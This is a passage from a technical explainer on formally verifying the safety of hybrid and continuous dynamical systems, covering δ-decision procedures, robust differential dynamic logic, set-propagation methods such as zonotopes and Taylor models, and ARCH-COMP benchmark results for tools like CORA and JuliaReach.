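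The result is not obvious, because the number of cells grows exponentially. In three dimensions, cells of width 2⁻²⁰ divide a unit cube into 2⁶⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁸, far too many to store. The program avoids storing them all by searching recursively. To find out whether a path of at most 2⁶⁰ arrows connects two cells, it tries every cell as a possible midpoint and checks each half in the same way for a path of at most 2⁵⁹ arrows. After 60 halvings, only single arrows remain, and it can check these directly. The program needs to store only about 60 levels at a time, with three cells per level and 60 bits per cell, or roughly 11,000 bits in total. However, the search could take longer than the age of the universe.

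No general method can do fundamentally better unless every problem in PSPACE has a faster solution. Blanc and Bournez showed in 2023 that any problem in PSPACE can be translated into a reachability question about a polynomially robust piecewise affine map. Together with the upper bound, this makes reachability PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Blanc's 2026 paper extends completeness to smooth maps, and to versions whose input includes functions on the real numbers, for both discrete and continuous time.

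Blanc's proof uses the base-4 tape from the beginning of this section, but with only S cells. Any two different configurations are then at least 4^(−(S+1)) apart, and the simulation stays correct under noise of about 2^(−9S) or somewhat less. For ten cells this is around 10⁻²⁸. The tolerated noise shrinks to zero as S grows, so the simulation of a machine with an unlimited tape tolerates no noise, and the undecidability proof does not carry over to robust systems. If memory is polynomially bounded, the tolerated noise is tiny but positive.

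These theorems treat the number of dimensions as fixed, but in practice the cell method is often usable only when that number is small. With cells of width 0.01, a unit cube has 10,000 cells in two dimensions, 10¹² in six and 10²⁴ in twelve. A common model of a drone has twelve state variables.

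## Can a program prove robust properties of a hybrid system?

The cell method is impractical with many variables, so working tools usually turn a reachability question into a formula and search for a solution or a proof. Robustness can help this search in several ways. One method always ends but allows a small error in one of its two answers. Another gives only exact answers but may run forever on fragile questions. A third restricts the language so that every true statement in it has an exact proof.

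### Questions that allow an error of δ

Consider the question "is there an x between −1 and 1 with x² ≤ −0.001?" Once such questions may contain the sine function, no program can answer all of them exactly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore ask less of the solver. For a chosen δ > 0, it must return one of two answers:

- "unsat": the formula has no solution.
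- "δ-sat": the formula has a solution once every condition is loosened by δ.

Loosening turns f(x) ≥ 0 into f(x) ≥ −δ, and x = 0 into |x| ≤ δ. When both answers are true, the solver may return either.

The question above has no solution, because squares are never negative. With δ = 0.01, the condition becomes x² ≤ 0.009, which x = 0 satisfies, so both answers are correct. With δ = 0.0005, it becomes x² ≤ −0.0005, which is still impossible, so only "unsat" is correct.

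The problem is solvable because the answers overlap. For a given Turing machine, let a be the binary number whose ith digit after the point is 1 if the machine has halted within i steps and 0 otherwise. A program can compute a to any accuracy by running the machine for long enough. But a is 0 exactly when the machine never halts, so no program can always decide whether a > 0. As *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) explains, a program can still choose correctly between "a > 0" and "a < δ". It computes a to within δ/4 and returns the first answer if the result is above δ/2, and the second otherwise.

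The decidability proof of Gao and colleagues applies this idea to a grid of points. The grid must be fine enough that no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point. For x² on the interval from −1 to 1 and δ = 0.01, about 800 points are enough. The program evaluates the formula approximately at each grid point.

This argument needs bounded variables. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) proves that the problem is undecidable without them. The proof uses questions like "is there an x with ax = 1?", where a is the number defined above. If a > 0, the solution is x = 1/a. If a = 0, there is no solution, even with δ = 0.01, because ax is always 0, which is not within 0.01 of 1. Only one answer is correct in each case, so a solver would have to decide whether the machine halts. If x may not exceed 1,000, a solution requires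 a ≥ 0.001, and a solver can answer using a good enough approximation of a.

### What "safe" and "δ-unsafe" mean

Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, apply δ-decisions to safety. A solution to their formula gives a starting state, a duration for each flow, and the states before and after each jump, which together obey the system's rules and end in a bad state. The analyst must bound the state space, the number of jumps (by k) and the duration of each flow (by M). If the formulas for 0, 1, …, k jumps are all "unsat", the system is safe within these bounds. If any of them is "δ-sat", the system is "δ-unsafe", meaning that the loosened system can reach the loosened bad set. The tool dReach, which Kong, Gao and colleagues present in *dReach* (2015), writes these formulas and passes them to the solver dReal.

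With δ = 0.1, every rule of the thermostat can be wrong by a tenth of a degree and the room still stays well away from the bad temperatures, so "safe" is the only correct answer. With δ = 0.5, the heater may wait until 18.5 degrees to turn on, and the loosened bad set also begins at 18.5. The solver may then report "δ-unsafe", although the exact thermostat is safe.

It may also report "safe" in that case, so a "safe" answer shows only that the exact model is safe for up to k jumps, not that the system tolerates errors of size δ. An analyst who wants a guaranteed margin must first add the deviations to the model and then check whether the enlarged model is safe.

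The bouncing ball that halves its speed at each bounce gets its kick only after infinitely many jumps, so "safe" is a correct answer for every jump limit k. But with δ = 0.01 the kick rule applies to any speed up to 0.01, which the ball reaches after seven bounces. When k is at least 8, "δ-unsafe" is therefore also correct, and the analyst cannot control which answer the solver returns. *Delta-Complete Reachability Analysis (Part I)* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) also uses δ-decisions to check invariants, which can cover any number of jumps.

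Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should treat a δ-unsafe system as unsafe, since no real machine follows its model exactly. This is convincing if δ is no larger than the machine's actual errors and the machine could deviate in the ways that loosening allows, but neither is guaranteed. For example, loosening the rule for a bounce lets the ball lose or gain speed, but a passive ball cannot gain speed from a bounce. The amount of loosening also depends on how the analyst writes a condition. With δ = 0.5, the condition θ ≥ 19 loosens by half a degree, but the equivalent condition 1000θ ≥ 19000 loosens by only 0.0005 degrees.

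In *ProbReach*, Shmarov and Zuliani (2014) accept false alarms so that their method works for virtually any hybrid system. Their tool handles random starting states and computes an interval, as narrow as the user likes, that is guaranteed to contain the probability of reaching the unsafe region.

### Procedures that may never end

A problem is quasi-decidable if some program never gives a wrong answer and always ends when the question is robust. It may run forever on other questions. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, trace this approach to Fränzle's work on the safety of hybrid systems.

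Only the "unsat" answer of a δ-decision procedure is exact, so the procedure alone is not enough. But if the solver also accepts the negation of every formula it accepts, a program can check a formula and its negation in parallel while shrinking δ, and stop when the solver returns "unsat" for either one. The table shows what happens for x between −2 and 2.

| Question: is there an x with… | Answer to the question, for small δ | Answer to its opposite, for small δ | Result |
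|---|---|---|---|
| x² ≤ −0.001 | unsat | δ-sat | Ends with "no" |
| x² ≤ 1 | δ-sat | unsat | Ends with "yes" |
| x² ≤ 0 | δ-sat | may be δ-sat for every δ | May never end |

The last question has the solution x = 0, but tightening the condition even slightly removes that solution. Its opposite, "x² > 0 for every x", is false, but loosening it even slightly makes it true. The program may therefore never get an exact answer.

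Whether a question is robust depends on what one perturbs. Franek and colleagues point out that the δ-decision method treats t = 0 as −|t| ≥ 0, which is always fragile because −|t| can never exceed zero. Under this reading, even "is there an x between −10 and 10 with x = 0?" is fragile. But if one perturbs the function x itself by adding any continuous function smaller than 1 in absolute value, the sum is still negative at −10 and positive at 10, so it must equal zero somewhere in between. The equation x² = 0 is fragile under both readings, since x² + 0.001 has no zero.

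Ratschan proved in 2014 that the safety of nonlinear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable. Abou El Wafa and Platzer group this result with δ-decisions because it also relies on perturbing formulas. The main difference for a user is that, on a fragile system, a δ-decision ends with an answer that may be a false alarm, while a quasi-decision procedure, like the cell method, may keep running.

### A logic of robust statements

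Abou El Wafa and Platzer published the third method in February 2026. Its basis is *differential dynamic logic*, an existing language for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. The system appears in it as a program α, built from a few kinds of instruction:

- x := v sets x to the value of v.
- ?φ continues only if the condition φ holds.
- x′ = v & φ lets x flow with velocity v for any length of time, as long as φ holds.
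- α; γ runs one program after another, α ∪ γ runs either one, and α* repeats α any finite number of times.

The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that some run of the program α reaches a state where φ holds. For example, ⟨θ′ = −0.1(θ − 30) & θ < 21⟩ θ > 20 means that the heater can bring the room above 20 degrees. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds at the end of every run. Since a flow may stop at any moment, [α]φ also covers every state along the flow, so it can express that the system stays safe.

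The robust version of the logic requires strict inequalities (>) in claims and weak ones (≥) in assumptions, as in "If x ≥ 1, then x > 0". When the statement is that some run reaches a region, a test counts as a claim, because the run must pass it. When the statement is that every run stays in a region, a test counts as an assumption, because runs that fail it don't matter.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer prove that the states satisfying a permitted claim always form an open set, so a permitted claim that is true in one state is also true in all states close enough to it. A "some run reaches" claim therefore may not contain the test ?(x = v). The claim that some run passes this test is true when x equals v but false if x is off by one billionth. If the test instead accepts any x less than 0.1 from v, x can deviate slightly from any passing value and still pass. An "every run stays" claim may use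 the exact test, because there the test only limits which runs the claim covers.

A provable claim therefore has some margin around every state, but the proof need not show how large it is.

### How a proof replaces flows and loops

Most differential equations have no explicit solution, so the proof system replaces a flow by many short steps. Abou El Wafa and Platzer's Euler-step axiom keeps a running bound ε on the error, which starts at 0. Each step of length h performs the updates

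x := x + hv and ε := (1 + hℓ)ε + ℓmh²/2.

Here m bounds the velocity and ℓ bounds its derivatives, both over a region somewhat larger than the one in which the steps must stay. The first term accounts for the old error, which grows by at most a factor of 1 + hℓ. The second is the new error from treating the velocity as constant during the step. The flow can reach φ if, after some number of steps, φ holds everywhere within ε of the computed state.

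Suppose ẋ = −x, starting at 1, and the claim is that x can fall below 0.5. The bounds m = 5 and ℓ = 1.1 are valid for |x| ≤ 4. With h = 0.1, the computed state plus ε never falls below 0.74, so this step size does not prove the claim. With h = 0.01, the computed state is about 0.466 after 76 steps and ε is about 0.032. Their sum is below 0.5, which proves the claim.

The axiom also implies the converse. If a flow can reach φ, we can prove it using a small enough step length, because φ describes an open set and so leaves a margin around the state the flow reaches.

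Loops need a different argument. If the starting states form a closed and bounded set and the claim is valid, some fixed number of repetitions works for all of them, so the proof can replace the unlimited loop with a limited one. For example, suppose a program doubles x any number of times, and the claim is that x can exceed 1. Four doublings are enough from any start between 0.1 and 1, but no fixed number is enough for every start above 0. The rule about inequalities excludes the second case because assumptions must use weak inequalities, which would also allow x = 0, where the claim is false.

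The proof system translates "every run stays" claims about flows into "some run reaches" claims. For example, a room that starts at 20 degrees with the heater off stays above 18.5 for an hour exactly when it can remain above 18.5 until the clock has passed one hour. The translation depends on the rule about inequalities. Suppose x starts at −0.5 and moves right at speed 1, and the flow may continue only while x < 0. Every run then keeps x < 0, but the translated claim requires a run that keeps x < 0 until x ≥ 0, which is impossible. The rule prevents this mismatch by requiring the assumption x < 0 to be x ≤ 0 instead.

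After these replacements, only statements about polynomials remain, and a program can decide those. The main theorem is that every valid statement in the reachability part of the logic has a proof if it has no free variables. A program can therefore confirm any such statement by searching for its proof. If a statement is not valid, the search may never end.

### Why unlimited safety is not covered

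The theorem covers "some run reaches" claims with unlimited loops and unlimited time, but it covers "every run stays" claims only if they contain no loops and their flows stay within given bounds of space and time. A search for proofs can therefore find any failure that the logic can express as reaching an open bad set, even if the failure occurs only after a million switches. But the theorem does not guarantee a proof that the thermostat stays safe forever, because the thermostat's program is a loop.

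No proof system could remove this limit entirely. The statement

[x := 0; (x := x + 1)*] φ

means that φ holds for every natural number x, since the loop may stop after any number of repetitions. With one such loop for each variable, one can state that a polynomial equation p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, by taking p² > 0 as φ. If every true statement of this kind had a proof, a program could search for a proof and for a solution at the same time, and one of the searches would succeed. But Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can decide whether such equations have solutions. Strict inequalities do not help, since p² is a whole number here and never lies between 0 and 1.

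Individual systems with loops can still be proved safe, usually by finding a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each repetition preserves. The rule about inequalities causes a new difficulty here, because an invariant is both an assumption and a claim, so its inequalities would have to be both weak and strict. Abou El Wafa and Platzer write that the difference between x > 0 and x ≥ 0 has no practical significance, which is reasonable for a sensor reading, but the difference does matter in an invariant.

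*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, June 2026) addresses this problem. One example is a cart whose position x must stay between −2 and 2. Every half unit of time, a controller sets the cart's velocity to −1 if x ≥ 1, to 1 if x ≤ −1, and otherwise to anything from −1 to 1. The condition −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 is a suitable invariant, but a cart that starts at −2 is on the edge of the safe set and has no margin. Platzer and Qian therefore let the system start anywhere in the safe set, but require it to be strictly inside the set at every later time up to the horizon. The cart meets this condition because it moves inwards from −2.

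Every valid claim of this kind has a proof if the differential equations are polynomial and the sets and time horizon are bounded. Near time zero, the proof relies on trajectories moving away from the edge at least as fast as some power of time. After that there is a positive margin, so numerical approximation is enough. A loop is safe for unlimited time if each repetition preserves an invariant in this sense, but someone must first find the invariant.

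This robustness is weaker than tolerance of constant noise. Suppose ẋ = v and v̇ = 1, x and v both start at 0, and x must not become negative. The exact solution, x = t²/2, is robustly safe by Platzer and Qian's definition. But if the velocity ẋ is always 0.1 too low, x falls to −0.005 at time 0.1, and any smaller constant error also makes x briefly negative. The system tolerates only errors that start at zero and grow with time, such as t/4. An engineer who expects a steady disturbance must therefore include it in the model.

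### Provable in principle and fast in practice

| Method | When it may run forever | Which answers are exact | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-decisions | Never, in theory | "Safe" | Limited jumps, time and space |
| Quasi-decidability | On fragile questions | All | Depends on the procedure |
| Robust differential dynamic logic | On statements that are not valid | Proofs | Reaching a state, with unlimited loops; staying safe, without loops and within bounds |
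| Platzer and Qian's theorem | On claims that are not robustly safe | Proofs | Staying safe during one flow of limited length |

None of these guarantees ensures a practical running time. Euler's method needs more than 100 million steps to follow ẋ = −x for ten units of time with an error bound below 0.01, although the equation has one variable and a simple exact solution. It needs so many because the error bound grows exponentially with time, even though the true errors shrink. The remaining arithmetic can also be slow. Abou El Wafa and Platzer call the general method for it, which takes doubly exponential time, a major bottleneck, but their theorem needs only a simpler case that takes singly exponential time. They leave an automatic version for KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for this logic, to future work.

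The δ-decision method has had a working tool, dReach, since 2014, although its running time also grows exponentially in the worst case. On a desktop computer, dReach analysed a detailed quadcopter model with three jumps in about 14 seconds and a model of irregular heart rhythm with 23 jumps in 135 seconds. A model of prostate cancer treatment took about six minutes with only two jumps. For a bouncing ball with air resistance, going from 10 jumps to 20 increased the time from 8 seconds to 39.

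A model's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Gao and colleagues report a system of three equations, with no term more complicated than a product of two variables, on which dReach did not finish in reasonable time because the library it uses to enclose the solutions of differential equations produced enclosures that grew out of control. Another tool, Flow*, quickly computed a tight enclosure of the same system, and Gao and colleagues note that such a tool could replace the library inside dReach.

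## How are reachable states enclosed when the disturbance is bounded?

*Set propagation* is a common way to analyse a system over a fixed horizon. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) describes it as computing one set of successor states after another, usually over short time intervals. Each set must contain every state the system can be in during its interval, for any disturbance within the bound. The main difficulty is that these enclosures can grow out of control, as dReach's did.

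### One variable and one disturbance

In the earlier system ẋ = −x + w, the disturbance w never exceeds 0.1 in size. If x starts anywhere in [0.9, 1.1], then by time 1 the middle of this interval moves from 1 to e^(−1), or about 0.368, and the starting error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.037. The disturbance can shift x by up to 0.1(1 − 0.368), or 0.063, in either direction. The exact reachable set at time 1 is therefore about [0.268, 0.468], with a half-width of 0.1.

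A cruder method uses only the Lipschitz constant of the undisturbed velocity. The constant is 1 here, so the velocities at two states differ by at most the distance between them. The half-width r of the enclosure may then have to grow at the rate r + 0.1. Starting from 0.1, it reaches 0.1e + 0.1(e − 1), or about 0.44, at time 1.

This bound is sound but loose, because the Lipschitz constant is the same whether the dynamics pull solutions together, as −x does, or push them apart, as x does. For ẋ = x + w, 0.44 is the exact half-width. For the original system, the exact half-width is still 0.1 at time 5, but the bound is almost 30. The error bound in Abou El Wafa and Platzer's Euler steps grows exponentially for the same reason.

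### The algorithm for a linear system

A linear system with several variables has the form ẋ = Ax + w, where A is a matrix and w stays in a bounded set W. Without a disturbance, a step of length h multiplies the state by the matrix e^(Ah). The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute a set V that contains every change the disturbance can cause within one step.
2. Compute a set Ω₀ that contains every state possible between time 0 and time h.
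3. Compute the next set, Ωₖ₊₁ = e^(Ah)Ωₖ ⊕ V, where ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other.
4. Repeat the third step until the sets cover the horizon, and check each one against the bad set.

The set Ωₖ covers all times from kh to (k + 1)h. In the scalar example with h = 0.1, e^(Ah) is 0.905 and V is [−0.0095, 0.0095]. Ω₀ is [0.805, 1.1], and ten sets cover the horizon. The last, for times 0.9 to 1, is [0.268, 0.507]. All ten are exact because the program used the sign of A and the exact V. Ignoring the decay within each step would have given a V of [−0.01, 0.01] and a half-width of 0.103 at time 1.

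Ω₀ is harder to compute with several variables because trajectories curve. Suppose a state circles the origin at distance 1 and turns by 0.1 radians per step. The straight line between its positions at times 0 and h is up to 0.00125 away from the arc. The program must therefore enlarge the region between the starting set and its image until it covers the arc. Halving the step reduces the distance between the line and the arc to about a quarter.

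Enclosing the states reached between sample times can take a lot of computing time. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, includes a beam that is fixed at one end and pulled at the other, with a load that can vary at any moment by up to 1%. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give times for a version with 2,000 variables. JuliaReach took 6.5 seconds when the model's state changed only at sample times and 869 seconds when it changed continuously. In the continuous case, it used steps about a thousand times shorter.

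### Adding a remainder for nonlinear systems

Most nonlinear systems have no matrix that carries every state forward, so the program replaces the velocity by a simpler function and treats the error as an extra disturbance. Suppose air drag slows a coasting vehicle according to v̇ = −v². Near v = 1,

−v² = 1 − 2v − (v − 1)².

While v stays between 0.9 and 1.1, the last term lies between −0.01 and 0. The vehicle therefore follows a linear equation with a bounded disturbance, and the linear algorithm applies. If the speed ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, an interval five times as wide, the extra disturbance would be up to 25 times as large. A wide enclosure thus produces a large remainder, which widens the next enclosure.

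The bound on the remainder holds only while the speed stays in the assumed range, so the program must also prove that the speed stays there. Suppose v starts between 0.95 and 1.05. Within the assumed range, v falls at a rate of at most 1.21. In a step of 0.1, it might fall to 0.829, which is outside the range, so the program cannot use the bound. In a step of 0.04, it can fall only to about 0.902, which confirms the assumption. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* for nonlinear systems (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2026) describes a similar check in JuliaReach. If the check fails, the program enlarges the remainder or shortens the step.

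A polynomial of higher degree can follow the function more closely. Let q be a polynomial that approximates one step of the system on the current enclosure R, and let E contain every possible error. Then q(R) ⊕ E contains every state after the step. Most tools take q from a Taylor series, which matches the function at one point, but this can fail badly on a wide set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, use the example

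1/(1 + 25x²) = 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …

Each term of the Taylor series is 25x² times as large as the one before, so the series converges only when |x| < 0.2. On the interval from −1 to 1, an enclosure based on the Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which approximates the function over the whole interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide. The choice of polynomial makes no difference when the system's step is a polynomial, because then neither method has to approximate anything.

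Splitting the starting set into narrow pieces also avoids the problem, but ten pieces for each of five variables make 100,000 pieces.

### The wrapping effect

An enclosure can also grow just because of how the program stores each set, even if the rest of the calculation is exact. Suppose a system rotates the plane by 45 degrees per step and the program stores every set as an upright box. After the first step, the smallest upright box around a rotated square with side 1 has side √2. The second step rotates this larger box, which then needs a box with side 2. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the enclosure has side (√2)⁸ = 16 and 256 times the square's area.

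Shorter steps make this worse. If the system makes the same full turn in 360 steps of one degree, the side of the box grows by a factor of about 480.

One remedy is to split the boxes, as *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) mentions. For a linear system, a better one is to multiply the original set by the matrix for all k steps together and put a box only around the result. After eight turns of 45 degrees, this matrix leaves every point where it is, so the box is the original square. With a disturbance, the same idea gives

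Ωₖ = e^(Akh)Ω₀ ⊕ e^(A(k−1)h)V ⊕ … ⊕ e^(Ah)V ⊕ V.

The program can enclose each of these sets in a box once, instead of repeatedly enclosing the boxes from earlier steps. Nonlinear systems have no such formula, so the program must store sets in a form that can turn and bend with the flow.

### Five ways to store a set

A **box** has one interval for each variable. It takes only two numbers per variable to describe, and the sum of two boxes is also a box. But a box cannot represent a relation between variables, such as y = x.

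A **zonotope** can represent such links. In the definition that Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, use in their work on learning disturbance bounds from data, it is the set of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1.

The point c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are the generators. A linear map multiplies the centre and every generator by its matrix, so a zonotope represents the turning square exactly. To add two zonotopes, the program adds their centres and joins their lists of generators.

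These lists grow with every step that adds V. When a list gets too long, the program replaces the small generators with a box, which brings back some wrapping. The largest number of generators allowed per dimension is the zonotope's order. In a benchmark with three vehicles that may lose radio contact at any time, the MATLAB tool CORA needed an order of 400 to prove one limit on the vehicles' spacing. To prove a stricter limit, it needed an order of 800 and steps half as long, which tripled the run time to 25 seconds.

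A **support function** gives the furthest extent of a convex set in a chosen direction ℓ, which is the largest value of ℓᵀx in the set. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) gives the formula for a zonotope:

ρ(ℓ) = ℓᵀc + |ℓᵀg₁| + … + |ℓᵀgₘ|.

To find how far a set extends in direction ℓ after a linear map M, the program evaluates the original set's support function in the direction Mᵀℓ. For the turning square, it rotates the direction backwards instead of rotating the square forwards. For a sum of sets, it adds their extents. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) notes that a box around a set with n variables needs 2n evaluations. If only one variable matters for safety, one or two directions are enough, whatever n is.

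A **Taylor model** expresses the current state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval for the error. It can represent bent sets and keeps track of which final states come from which starting states. Its weakness is that it can require many coefficients. A polynomial of degree 4 has 126 coefficients in five variables and 1,820 in twelve, and each state variable needs its own polynomial. In its 2026 nonlinear results, JuliaReach limited the number of coefficients by using degree 1 in the starting state and higher degrees only in time.

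A **polynomial zonotope** is a zonotope that also allows products and powers of the factors αᵢ. For example, the points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1 form an arc of a parabola. Every convex set that contains this arc also contains the point (0, 1), which is 0.87 away from the arc. A polynomial map turns a polynomial zonotope into another one, but each product of two sets multiplies the number of generators. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope is exactly the graph of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, so such functions always need a remainder.

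| Representation | Exact operations | Main cost | Where it loses precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Sums | Very low | Turning and links between variables |
| Zonotope | Linear maps and sums | Generators accumulate at each step | Bent sets, intersections and reducing the order |
| Support function | Linear maps and sums of convex sets | One value per direction and step | Bent sets, intersections and directions left out |
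| Taylor model | Polynomial maps up to the chosen degree | Number of coefficients | Wide sets and intersections |
| Polynomial zonotope | Polynomial maps and sums | Products multiply generators | Non-polynomial functions, intersections and reducing the order |

### Why switching is the hardest step

At a switch, the program intersects the enclosure with the guard. It applies the jump rule to the intersection, merges the resulting pieces and continues with the flow of the new mode. If the jump is optional, the program must also continue with the flow of the old mode.

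The intersection is difficult because most representations cannot store it exactly. Cutting a square along its diagonal leaves a triangle, which is not a zonotope because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018) points out a similar problem with support functions, since there is no simple formula for the extent of an intersection. CORA often uses constrained zonotopes, whose factors must also satisfy linear equations. These can represent the triangle exactly, but CORA may have to enclose it in a simpler set before continuing.

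Merging is necessary because different states reach the guard at different times. If the thermostat's room starts between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees with the heater off, it reaches 19 degrees after 32 to 92 minutes. With six-minute steps, 11 enclosures meet the guard. Merging them adds no states here because the temperature is 19 in every piece, but with more variables the merged set usually contains states that were in none of the pieces. Without merging, the number of pieces can multiply at every switch. This growth prevented the tool Ariadne from completing its analysis of a spacecraft that could abort its approach at any time between minutes 120 and 150.

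Althoff and colleagues varied this window in a four-variable linear model of the spacecraft. When the spacecraft aborted at exactly minute 120, CORA took 11 seconds and JuliaReach took about one second. When the spacecraft could abort at any time in the first 240 minutes, CORA took 239 seconds and JuliaReach produced no result.

The hardest case is *grazing* contact, in which a trajectory barely touches the guard. Suppose the system switches when y ≤ 0, and y = d + t² near the moment of closest approach. If d is positive, there is no switch. If d = −0.0001, the trajectory would spend 0.02 units of time in the guard, so changing d from 0 to −0.0001 changes the timing by 200 times as much. When the starting set includes both positive and negative values of d, the analysis must follow both the trajectories that switch and those that do not. Splitting the set only makes the uncertain piece smaller,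 because one piece will still contain both kinds.

The nonlinear competition tests this with a predator–prey model whose trajectories loop around a circular guard. Every trajectory enters and leaves the circle at the bottom, but at the top some just miss it and others briefly enter it. A tool must find both the trajectories that cross the boundary twice and those that cross it four times. Its final enclosure must contain all these trajectories and have an area of at most 0.01.

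| Tool | Time in 2026 (seconds) | Area of final enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 1.6 | 0.00009 |
| CORA | 9.6 | 0.0089 |
| DynIbex | 21 | 0.00065 |
| Ariadne | 81 | 0.00025 |

All four tools succeeded, although CORA came close to the limit. But the benchmark is mild in one respect, because the equations are the same inside and outside the circle and the jump leaves the state unchanged. Trajectories that switch therefore stay close to those that do not. A jump that moved the state far away would separate them.

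Tools can avoid these intersections in some models. For the three vehicles, CORA and JuliaReach replaced the switching with a continuous system with uncertain parameters. In a model of an electric car brake, the jumps depend only on a clock, and JuliaReach handled 1,001 of them in 0.1 seconds. The number of jumps therefore matters less than the shape of the guard and the uncertainty about when the system reaches it.

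### Outward rounding

Computer arithmetic can make a correct algorithm unsound. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal places and rounds to the nearest value. It stores 1/3 as the interval [0.333, 0.333], which does not contain 1/3. With *outward* rounding, it rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so it stores [0.333, 0.334]. Multiplying this by 3 gives [0.999, 1.002], which contains the correct answer, 1.

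Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits, so each rounding widens the interval very little. But an analysis can involve very many roundings. JuliaReach took 320,181 steps to analyse one chemical reaction, and each step has many operations. Without outward rounding, a proof that a system avoids the bad set by a small margin could be wrong.

According to Geretti and colleagues, Ariadne controls the rounding of all its operations, DynIbex accounts for rounding errors, and JuliaReach uses rigorous interval bounds in its Taylor models. They mention no such control for CORA.

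### What current tools can do

None of the systems in these two competition categories contains a neural network. The table compares the 2026 linear results with those in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Althoff, Forets and colleagues, 2025). The times, in seconds, are for models that evolve continuously. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| Linear benchmark | Variables | CORA 2025 | CORA 2026 | JuliaReach 2025 | JuliaReach 2026 |
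|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in a block | 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Heat in a block | 8,000 | 49 | 22 | – | – |
| Heat in a block | 125,000 | 2,447 | 1,193 | – | – |
| Beam with a varying load | 2,000 | 94 | 68 | – | 869 |
| Car powertrain, largest starting set | 51 | 243 | 227 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Spacecraft, abort at any time | 4 | 204 | 239 | – | – |

The heat benchmark suits support functions because it has no switches or disturbances and its safety condition concerns only the temperature at the centre of the block. CORA used zonotopes for the two larger versions in 2025 and support functions in 2026, when it took about half as long. Neither tool solved the version with a million variables.

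Small differences in run time between years mean little. On the simplest spacecraft problem, CORA took 19 seconds in 2025 and 52 seconds in 2026 with the same step sizes and zonotope order. Differences between tools depend heavily on their settings. On the powertrain problem, CORA used steps of 0.0001 seconds, while JuliaReach used steps at least 20 times as long.

Experts usually choose these settings by hand for each benchmark. The organisers therefore also generate random problems that the developers have not seen, with bad sets placed close to the reachable states. In 2025 CORA took 396 seconds on the largest of these, which had 1,000 variables. In 2026 it solved one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, less than the 37 seconds it needed for one with 100. JuliaReach, which used a simple loop that shortened the steps until it had an answer, solved none of the 2026 problems with 500 or more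 variables.

Nonlinear systems are much smaller. The next table gives the 2026 times in seconds from Geretti and colleagues.

| Nonlinear benchmark | Variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a planned path | 10 | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme reaction, start known to ±0.01 | 7 | 24 | 9.3 | 12 | 1.1 |
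| Enzyme reaction, start known to ±0.1 | 7 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
| Spacecraft | 4 | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Electrical grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 algebraic equations | – | 299 | – | – |

For the enzyme reaction, making the starting set ten times as wide in each direction increased CORA's run time 27-fold and DynIbex's about 150-fold. DynIbex also had to split the set, and its final interval for one concentration was 2.07 wide, compared with 0.031 for JuliaReach. For the coupled oscillators, CORA split the starting set into 13 parts and added two artificial guards to keep the enclosure from growing uncontrollably.

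JuliaReach's fast result for the car proves less than the other two because it treats the disturbances to steering and acceleration as unknown constants. The disturbances can change at any moment, but JuliaReach does not support disturbances that vary over time. Treating them as constant can miss the worst case. For example, suppose a frictionless spring starts at rest at x = 0 and follows ẍ = −x + w, where w is at most 0.1 in size. A constant w moves the spring by at most 0.2. If w changes sign at the end of every swing, the spring reaches 0.4 on the second swing, 0.6 on the third and 2 on the tenth. The car's feedback controller may prevent such growth, but an analysis with constant disturbances cannot prove that it does.

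Flow*, which propagates Taylor models, and SpaceEx, an older tool for linear hybrid systems, competed in earlier years but not in 2025 or 2026, so neither has recent competition times. Flow* took part in the nonlinear category in 2020 (*ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*). JuliaReach can still read SpaceEx's model files.

Better settings can matter as much as better algorithms. In one benchmark, three chemicals react at very different speeds, and a tool must enclose the sum of their concentrations at time 40 to within 0.00001. JuliaReach took 3,810 seconds on the most extreme version, according to Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. In 2026 it took 217 seconds, mainly because its developers had found better settings and changed them during the run. The sum is in fact constant, because the three rates of change always add up to zero, and the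 theorem prover KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds for all reaction rates and unlimited time.

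## How is safety shown for unlimited time against the worst disturbance?

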